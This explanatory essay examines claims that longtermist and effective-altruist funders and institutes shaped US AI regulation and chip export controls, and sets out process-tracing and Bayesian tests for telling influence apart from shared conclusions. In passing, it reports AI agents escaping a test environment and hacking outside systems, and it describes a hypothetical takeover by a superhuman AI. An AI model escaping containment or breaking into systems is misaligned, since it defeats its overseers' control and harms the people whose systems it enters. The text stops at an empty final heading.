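# Longtermist influence on AI and chip policy: the critiques, the replies and how to test them

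## Longtermism, its funders and the policies in dispute

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Since 2023, critics of American technology policy have argued that philanthropies and research institutes whose leaders hold this view steered the United States government towards regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and cutting China off from the chips that AI systems run on. The critics come from the left and the right, from the AI industry, and in some cases from the AI safety movement. Defenders reply that the institutes practised ordinary advocacy, and that officials reached the same conclusions for their own reasons, mainly to do with China's military.

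### The moral argument

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill settled on the usual definition of longtermism in a note added to the post *‘Longtermism’* in November 2021. He distinguishes longtermism, the view that the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time, from strong longtermism, the view that it is *the* key priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger view.

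"The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from the number of people who may yet live. Its main estimate of the expected number, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability, is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. The estimate is this large because even a slight chance that humanity settles other planets, or that conscious digital minds come to exist, outweighs everything else in the average. The paper's most restricted estimate, which leaves out both possibilities, is 10<sup>14</sup>. Even then, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a million lives.

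Greaves and MacAskill accept the objection that the effects of many present decisions fade, or become impossible to foresee, long before they reach most of these people. They look for exceptions in persistent states, which are conditions that last extremely long once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world in which an AI system, or a dictator who commands one, holds power permanently. The term existential risk covers both, because it means the risk of an event that permanently destroys or curtails humanity's long-term potential.

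Longtermism is one strand of a wider movement, effective altruism (EA). EA's adherents use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good and then act on the answer, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009 as a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Malaria and factory farming were early causes.

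Longtermists came to AI through the same habit of comparing causes by what each dollar achieves. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the value of AI safety work, so they assume figures they consider cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that risk by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, or 100 lives on the restricted one. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives.

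The one-in-a-hundred figure is little more than a guess, but even on the restricted estimate it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the ranking. Opponents do better to attack the premises. They can deny that possible future people count in this way, or that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits should guide action. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on letting such probabilities guide action.

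### From philosophy to Washington

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which advanced AI could go permanently wrong. In the first, a system far more capable than people seeks resources for its own ends and eliminates or suppresses humanity as an obstacle. In the second, an authoritarian country builds such a system before anyone else, uses it to dominate the world and fixes its ruler's ideology in place indefinitely. The first risk is a reason for caution and agreement between rivals, while the second can easily become a case for keeping China behind. The policy work that Greaves and MacAskill recommend aims at cooperation between countries and companies, so longtermist premises do not by themselves imply support for chip controls.

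Most of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna fund it through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped the couple give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and AI safety, which it began supporting in 2015.

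In *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained why a charity would take an interest in government by citing a precedent from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter, who later became defence secretary, and his co-authors on the resulting report to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law that Carter helped to draft, and under it the United States paid to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy hoped for something comparable with AI, and Muehlhauser wrote openly that it would fund "practice and influence" as well as research.

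Open Philanthropy was often unsure whether success in a given policy campaign would be good or bad. Muehlhauser thought that tighter AI regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

Three other organisations recur in the dispute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University, founded in early 2019. CSET says it was founded to give policymakers "high-quality analysis of emerging technologies" and their security implications. Open Philanthropy says it incubated the centre. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

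RAND, a nonprofit research institution, is much older and has advised the American military since the 1940s. Matheny became its president in July 2022, after working in the Biden White House. Under him, RAND expanded its work on AI with help from Open Philanthropy grants.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays for people with technical knowledge to work temporarily in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. Open Philanthropy was an early funder, and Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, previously worked at CSET.

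### Who counts as a longtermist

Critics tend to treat these organisations, the people who pass through them and anyone who warns of AI catastrophe as a single network, but which people and institutes belong to it is disputed. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that in September 2026, after several prominent figures had called for slower AI development, the US Defense Department responded with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". The administration's targets included Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He has never identified as an effective altruist, though Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

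Many effective altruists do not put the far future first. Some 1,850 of them rated causes in the movement's own 2024 survey. According to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, around 70 per cent gave AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave one to global health and poverty. Zachary Robinson, who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That gap has narrowed at Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. It pledged $1 billion to the global health charity GiveWell in 2026, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in the same year.

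A person can also fear an AI catastrophe without being a longtermist or an effective altruist. Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, pointed to a forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2052. If such a system might kill everyone now alive, the argument for preventing it hardly depends on the far future. Yglesias (2022), in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, likewise argued that the controversial part of the case is an empirical claim about the next few decades, and that anyone who accepted it would want to act, whatever their ethics.

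Whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that only the eight billion or so people now alive count, and that the catastrophe would kill them all. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, which put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, $1 billion of AI safety work would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, while malaria nets would save 250,000. AI safety then comes out ahead only if future generations count too. But at 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the same money would save four million present lives. The two causes are equal at a risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is higher than that, and accepts the guess about what the money can achieve, can put AI first without longtermism.

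Some risks fit this reasoning badly. The post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* objects that concern for people alive today readily justifies fighting only one existential risk, extinction. It argues that a stable world dictatorship that left most of them alive would be terrible mainly because it would last so long. Replying to Alexander, MacAskill conceded that people with shorter time horizons might currently favour the same work as longtermists, but he called this agreement very fragile and said new evidence or more money could upset it.

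Public statements show how widely the worry has spread. In May 2023, leading researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Both organisers are close to the effective altruist world, and the Center for AI Safety has taken Open Philanthropy's money, but few people would call Bannon a longtermist. Grants don't reliably show belief either, since Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy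 would support useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI.

### How the United States restricts chips

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the country, the buyer and the intended use. A licence requirement amounts to a ban in practice when BIS announces that it will presume that every application should be denied.

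The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers. BIS lists foreign companies, universities and other bodies that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and sellers then need a licence to supply them, even with goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Listed buyers can get round this by using other names. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to a Chinese military university, but shell companies kept supplying them, and the university went on to build new supercomputers with Xeons.

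The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to certain goods made outside the United States if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American firm is party to the sale, but the designer has probably used American software to lay out the chip, and the factory certainly relies on American machines. The factory therefore needs a licence from BIS before it can fill the order, and it risks losing access to the machines if it goes ahead without one. The United States had already used similar measures against the chip design arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and forced it out of the market for several years.

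Such leverage exists because few firms can do each step of chipmaking. In 2022, according to CSIS, three companies with most of their staff in America led the market for chip design software, every advanced chip factory depended on American equipment, and the American designer Nvidia had, by one estimate, 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. To train a large model, AI developers need the processing power, or compute, of thousands of these chips linked together in data centres. Because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, a government can hope to count them and control who receives them, although smugglers do move some. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they can cross borders as files.

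### The policies in dispute

The Biden administration used all of these tools on 7 October 2022. The new controls required a licence, with a presumption of denial, to sell anyone in China chips that exceeded both 300 trillion operations per second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS. The connection speed threshold limited the controls to chips meant for linking together in data centres, so China could still buy those used in games consoles. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips and the components of that equipment.

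President Biden's executive order on AI, of 30 October 2023, required American companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also contained many provisions on other matters, such as privacy and discrimination. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature went further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and those developers could have faced lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

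Chips became central to the argument again in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In April it had begun to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS dropped the presumption of denial for the considerably more powerful H200 and began to judge applications to sell it to China case by case.

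## What the critics claim, and how to state it so that it can be tested

Critics have blamed longtermists for many of these policies, but they disagree about what the longtermists did and who gained from it. Jacob Davis, writing in a socialist magazine, accuses them of pushing America into a cold war with China. Scholars of AI ethics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry allege a coordinated campaign to frighten the public. Some people who themselves fear an AI catastrophe think effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies.

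### Longtermists as China hawks

In May 2023, Davis argued in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* that longtermists feared authoritarian governments would acquire advanced AI and had quietly pressed the White House for years to take a harder line on China. Other commentators attributed the October 2022 chip controls to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. Davis read public documents as evidence that longtermists had been "key players" in the decision, mainly because people who had called for such controls at CSET went on to work in the White House.

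In 2024 Davis made a stronger claim in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, that CSET gave every indication of having "carefully directed" the controls. "Key players" could mean that longtermists were one of several groups whose support helped, and that officials would have acted without them. "Carefully directed" implies that the content of the controls depended on CSET. In 2023 Davis had also fallen back on a much weaker claim, that even if longtermists did not produce the policy, it carried their stamp of approval. That would be true even if no official had listened to them.

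### Extinction and present harm

The ethics scholars' complaint is mainly about attention. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *First Monday* in 2024 that a bundle of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The last letters of the acronym stand for effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and they think talk of existential risk helps the companies in the race. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they argue that a company can present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and avoids answering for the harm those products do.

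Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the movement recruits people and spreads its ideas by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and policymakers in America and Europe had begun turning to it for solutions. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community sustains itself, and showing that it changed a particular policy would take a different kind of study.

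Both papers appeared in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

Displacement is hard to establish, because the critic has to estimate how much attention officials would otherwise have paid to present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with present harms as well as the most powerful models, so one concern need not push out the other. A milder form of the complaint is consistent with this example. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets too much attention, from enthusiasts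 as well as pessimists, and that this weakens the governance of AI.

### The campaign against "doomers"

On the right, the most persistent critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said effective altruist billionaires had financed with $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. In March 2026 Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

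The whole administration took up the charge in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several outside companies and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new calls for reform.

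At the Pentagon, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, Nolan and Forlini report, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called their ideology dangerous. The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House began to circulate there. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the memo's claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, the technology executive Shyam Sankar (2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply.

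Wang (2026) tried to document the coordination in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review. On 21 July OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and got into outside systems. Two days later the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies asked the government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to slow down the automation of AI research.

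Wang calls this a "premeditated effort" and points out that both congressmen had accepted donations from Anthropic, and that two nonprofits behind the letter had personal and financial ties to effective altruism. But an escape on that scale would alarm legislators and AI researchers without any prompting, and Lieu cited it in his press release as the reason for the bill. Both a prepared campaign and genuine alarm would produce quick reactions.

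The fear is also widespread. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll doesn't show what caused the fear, so Sacks could still reply that the donors' money did.

### Too close to the companies

Other critics share the fear of catastrophe but doubt that effective altruists will prevent it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and calls on humanists to take the lead. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, warned in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. Torres (2026), a much more hostile critic, takes a similar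 view of the companies in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, which calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres expects its stock market flotation to bring the movement billions of dollars.

Critics use the same relationships to support opposite arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who once helped to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The White House memo calls such ties "the Anthropic knot" and uses them to present the company as part of the doom campaign. A critic like Williams sees them as a reason to doubt that the movement will ever stand up to the company.

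### Where the critics contradict each other

Davis and the Trump administration disagree about which side the network is on. Davis says it pushed Washington into confrontation with China. According to Scribner, the administration argues that the movement's ideas would put America at risk of falling behind China. Ahmed's view is closer to Davis's. On the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed traced much of the AI safety field to American hostility towards China and the fear that China will build AGI first.

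People who know the network from the inside also disagree. In one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main website for debate, a participant remembered CSET as known for correcting exaggerated accounts of Chinese AI, because the people involved thought such fears made an arms race more likely. Another replied that export controls, which some of the same people supported, were a central example of hawkishness. The second participant also guessed that people in the network became hawkish after moving to Washington, where looking soft on China is a disadvantage. If so, some of the influence ran from the government to the network.

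The critics contradict each other less once they name the policy they mean. Davis writes about chip controls, which hold back China, while the administration is attacking a slowdown that would hold back American companies. Someone who mainly wants AI to develop more slowly everywhere could support both, but a person who supports chip controls so that America wins the race would oppose the slowdown. The claim that "the network is hawkish" is therefore too vague to test, but a claim about what CSET's staff recommended on chip sales in a given year can be checked against their publications.

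The critics also disagree about whether the network serves the AI industry or wants to cripple it. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presents it as a means of getting policies that favour Silicon Valley. Sacks accuses it of trying to strangle the industry with regulation. But he has also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit the company and stifle newcomers, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. That motive would explain why a company might ask for regulation, which Trump said in September he did not understand. Any large company might want the same advantage, so this explanation depends less on longtermism.

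### Is Eric Schmidt a longtermist?

None of these claims can be tested until the critics say who belongs to the network. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and which reported in 2021. The commission wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China in advanced chips. If Schmidt is a longtermist, its report is evidence that the network shaped policy, but if he is not, it is evidence that people outside the network had reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

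Davis counted Schmidt among the longtermists, citing donations to a political fund called Future Forward and links between longtermists and Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in 2023. One objected that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism, had done much to speed up AI, and seemed to see it much like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its rivals. Another called this a "no true Scotsman" argument, in which a group's defenders disown any member who embarrasses them. A reader who agreed with Davis said that Schmidt had spoken about existential risk from AI and had funded, through Future Forward, the longtermist Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress. The reply was that Schmidt appeared to have given to Future Forward to defeat Trump.

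One participant thought the distinction unimportant because leading longtermists treat their cause as mostly a matter of AI risk. Another pointed out that even if most longtermists worry about AI, most people who worry about AI may not be longtermists. If worrying about AI were enough to make someone part of the network, a majority of the Americans in Politico's poll would belong to it too.

A definition this loose makes the critique impossible to refute. Almost anyone who supports a policy on AI has at some time expressed concern about AI, so a critic can always find a longtermist behind the policy. Gebru and Torres include even more people. Their list of billionaires who subscribe to TESCREAL ideologies, or at least to the techno-utopian future these promise, includes Dustin Moskovitz, who finances much of the AI safety movement. It also includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,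 who has ties to one of the industry groups named in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation of apparently paid posts, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Torres defends treating the two camps together because their visions of the future are "more or less identical", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. That may be reasonable in a history of ideas, but it fails as an account of who controls policy, because someone on the list gets what they want whether the government regulates AI or leaves it alone.

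Wang infers membership in the effective altruism movement from forum accounts, past jobs, donations and funders. The evidence is fairly good for Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight AI Standards, one of the nonprofits behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The evidence is thin for Hedley's colleague Steven Adler. Wang connects Adler to the movement through the founder of an institute where Adler once worked, and through a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. With enough links of this kind, a critic could connect almost anyone in the AI industry to effective altruism.

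A definition can also be too strict. If only people who call themselves longtermists count, anyone can leave the network by changing how they describe themselves, and defenders can deny every case. This matters in practice. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the same forum, says that many former effective altruists now describe themselves only as working on AI safety.

A critic can avoid both mistakes by listing the organisations and people before checking who supported the policy, and documenting a tie for each, such as a grant or a job. CSET qualifies because Open Philanthropy funded it, and so do the people who worked there. Schmidt would need a similar tie, because concern about AI is not enough. Such a list shows who acted but not why, so a critic who blames longtermism itself also needs evidence of what these people believed.

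### Four separate claims

Even with an agreed list, the statement that longtermists influenced AI policy combines four claims: that the network paid for work on the policy, gained access to officials, changed how those officials saw AI, and changed what they decided. For the October 2022 controls, the four claims might read as follows.

| Claim | Stated for the October 2022 controls | What would count against it |
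|---|---|---|
| Payment | Open Philanthropy funded the organisations on the list, and they used the money to work on chip controls before October 2022. | The grants came later, or paid for unrelated work. |
| Access | People from these organisations advised the officials who wrote the rules, or helped to write them from government posts. | They had no contact with those officials, and their own posts gave them no part in the rules. |
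| Officials' views | The network's work led officials to see chips as the way to limit China's AI. | The same officials already thought so before they met the network's work. |
| Decision | Without the network, the controls would have been absent, later or different in content. | Officials would have issued the same rules at the same time anyway. |

Payment is the easiest claim to check, and the critics often stop there or go straight from it to their conclusion. Weiss-Blatt's map is about where campaigners get their money, but Sacks concludes from it that the donors manufactured public opinion. Access is harder to establish, because the critic has to show that the right people held the right posts at the right time. Davis's remark about an "open door" to the White House is a claim about access, as is Politico's reporting on the fellows the Horizon Institute places in Congress. Sacks's complaint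 about Biden's staff is weaker evidence of access, because they joined Anthropic after they had lost their power to make decisions.

More than half a dozen sceptical researchers made the claim about officials' views in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. They said that a dense network of staff, financed by hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety. One of them thought that repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk. Admirers proudly make much the same claim. At an effective altruism conference in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes said that without these "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today, according to eNCA. Sceptics and admirers both have reasons to exaggerate the movement's power, and neither group can observe what officials would have thought without it.

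Even when officials change their minds, policy may not change for long. Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk*, which covers 2015 to 2024, treats the AI safety movement as an epistemic community, much as Ahmed and colleagues do, but concludes that the movement failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either the United States or China. Officials under Biden were receptive to safety regulation at first, but great-power rivalry, political division and pressure to deregulate worked against it. Conversely, a chip expert who joins a government department might change policy without changing officials' aims, by altering a technical threshold in a rule whose purpose they had already settled.

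The claim about decisions is one of direct causal influence, meaning that without the network's actions the policy would have been absent, later or different in content. The main alternative is a shared conclusion, where officials favoured the same policy as the network but would have adopted it anyway. Davis's statement that CSET directed the controls requires direct causal influence, but the stamp of approval fits either explanation equally well. Critics also need to say which difference they mean. If CSET's work only settled the connection speed at which the controls applied, that would be real influence but would fall far short of showing that there would have been no controls without CSET.

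## Tests that separate influence from agreement

When a government adopts a policy a year after a think tank recommended it, the think tank may have influenced the decision, or the government may have reached the same conclusion on its own. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Political scientists have worked on this problem mainly by studying lobbyists and environmental campaigners. Some political scientists describe a kind of influence that works best on politicians who already agree, which makes influence harder to distinguish from agreement.

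### Four tests of an explanation

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one event against the detailed record of how it came about. Stephen Van Evera described four such tests in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) classifies them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

A hypothetical case shows how influence differs from agreement. In March, a research institute publishes a report urging the government to license exports of powerful drone engines. The following January, the trade ministry introduces a licensing rule. The claim to test is that the ministry would not have introduced the rule without the institute.

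Suppose the institute's staff met the ministry's export team three times that summer. Influence makes such meetings more likely, but officials who have already made up their minds also consult experts. The meetings are therefore a straw in the wind, evidence that makes the claim slightly more plausible and whose absence would make it slightly less so.

A hoop test is one that the claim must pass to survive. If the institute caused the rule, the ministry cannot have settled on it before anyone there knew of the institute's work. A ministry memo from the previous year that ordered staff to draft the rule would therefore rule out the claim. If the ministry decided after March, the claim survives, but so does the same claim about every other organisation that had recommended licensing by then.

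Smoking-gun evidence is enough to establish that the institute influenced the minister, though the claim can be true without it. Suppose the minister rejected licensing in October, and private minutes from November record that the institute's briefing changed the minister's mind. Such a record would be very hard to explain if the institute made no difference. But few successful advocates leave this kind of evidence, so failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly.

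A doubly decisive test establishes one explanation and eliminates the others. If the law obliged the ministry to log every outside contribution and the reason for each decision, a complete and honest log would show whether those contributions changed its decisions. Single tests this powerful are rare in social science, and Collier suggests combining weaker ones instead. His example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which hoop tests clear two suspects in the death of a racehorse trainer. Several clues, most of them weak on their own, then indicate that the horse killed him.

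Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete. For example, an allied government might have asked for the engine controls, and both the institute and the ministry might have been responding to that request. A researcher who considered only the institute and the ministry would miss the actual cause.

The strength of evidence also depends on background knowledge. If the ministry's rule contains a phrase from the institute's report, someone has to check whether other specialists already used it. Collier makes the same point about the surgical knife the dead trainer had with him, which proves he planned to harm the horse only if nobody would carry such a knife for another reason.

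Rival explanations can also each be partly true, as Collier noted in a 2019 addendum that drew on work by Sherry Zaks. The ministry might have decided on controls by itself and then taken the engine-power threshold from the institute. The early memo would refute the claim that the ministry would have made no rule without the institute, but not the claim that it would have set a different threshold.

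### Putting numbers on the evidence

The addendum also recommends Bayesian methods, which replace the yes-or-no classification with degrees. Their basic formula is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds of direct influence against a shared conclusion before the researcher looks at a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if there was direct influence, divided by the probability of finding it if there was only a shared conclusion. A ratio above one favours influence, and a ratio below one favours agreement. With some invented probabilities, the four tests look like this:

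| Test | Chance of finding the evidence under direct influence | Chance under a shared conclusion | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 0.025 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

In the drone engine case, a researcher might start with a 20 per cent chance of influence, or odds of one to four, because most think-tank reports change nothing. The researcher then finds that the rule reuses an unusual definition from the institute's report. Suppose the chance of this is 60 per cent if the institute influenced the decision and 10 per cent if it did not, because officials sometimes borrow wording to save time. The reuse is then six times as likely with influence as without it, so the odds rise to six to four, or a 60 per cent chance.

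Next the researcher finds a memo showing that officials were already discussing controls before the institute began its work. Suppose the chance of such a memo is 15 per cent under direct influence and 60 per cent under a shared conclusion. The ratio is one quarter, so the probability of influence falls to about 27 per cent. The 15 and 60 per cent estimates must both take the borrowed definition into account, or the researcher could count the same information twice, for example by treating two newspaper articles based on one interview as separate evidence.

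If the researcher had searched a complete archive and found no such memo, the probability would have risen from 60 to 76 per cent. But if the ministry had released only one in ten of its memos, finding none would have raised it only to 61 per cent. National-security decisions are usually closer to the second case because most of the records are secret, so failing to find a memo is weak evidence.

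The formula also helps to show where people disagree. Someone who started at even odds and accepted the same two ratios would end at 60 per cent instead of 27, and the only disagreement would be about how often think tanks matter. The numbers are guesses, but a critic who writes them down has to estimate how often the same evidence would turn up without any influence.

### From information to changed behaviour

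Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell designed a framework for judging whether nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) affect environmental treaties. Much of the earlier literature had taken NGO influence for granted. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), Betsill and Corell say that NGOs have influence when they intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Their 2008 definition also requires that the behaviour differ from what would have occurred otherwise.

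*The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) gives the fullest account of how the framework works. A researcher traces what the NGO did, what it communicated to governments and what happened next, and looks for effects in five places. Three are in the negotiating process: how people understand the issue, what reaches the agenda, and what positions the key governments take. The other two are the procedural and substantive parts of the outcome. Influence is low if the NGO tried but achieved none of these effects, medium if it shaped some of the process, and high if it shaped the process and the researcher can also link its participation to the outcome.

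The steps resemble critics' claims about longtermists. Access is only a precondition for influence, a change in officials' views would count as medium influence, and a change in the decision would count as high. But an NGO can reach the medium level even if the final agreement would have been identical without it. Longtermists could therefore have "medium influence" on chip policy even if officials would have adopted the same controls without them.

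The hardest part is over-determination, where several causes each suffice to produce the result. An NGO may persuade a government that was about to change its position for economic reasons. Betsill and Corell try to control for this by combining different types of data, sources and methods. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applies the framework to the negotiations on the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Even with such a framework, the researcher has to infer the counterfactual, for instance from the position a government held before the contact, or from how similar governments behaved without such contact.

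Rietig used the framework to study academics at the United Nations climate talks, attending 84 meetings between 2009 and 2011 and interviewing 21 government delegates. Academics had the most influence when they gave advice before a government had decided its national position, and when they had the personal contacts to join its delegation or see the negotiating text. A researcher who examines only the last months before a decision may therefore miss this influence.

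### Why different measures give different answers

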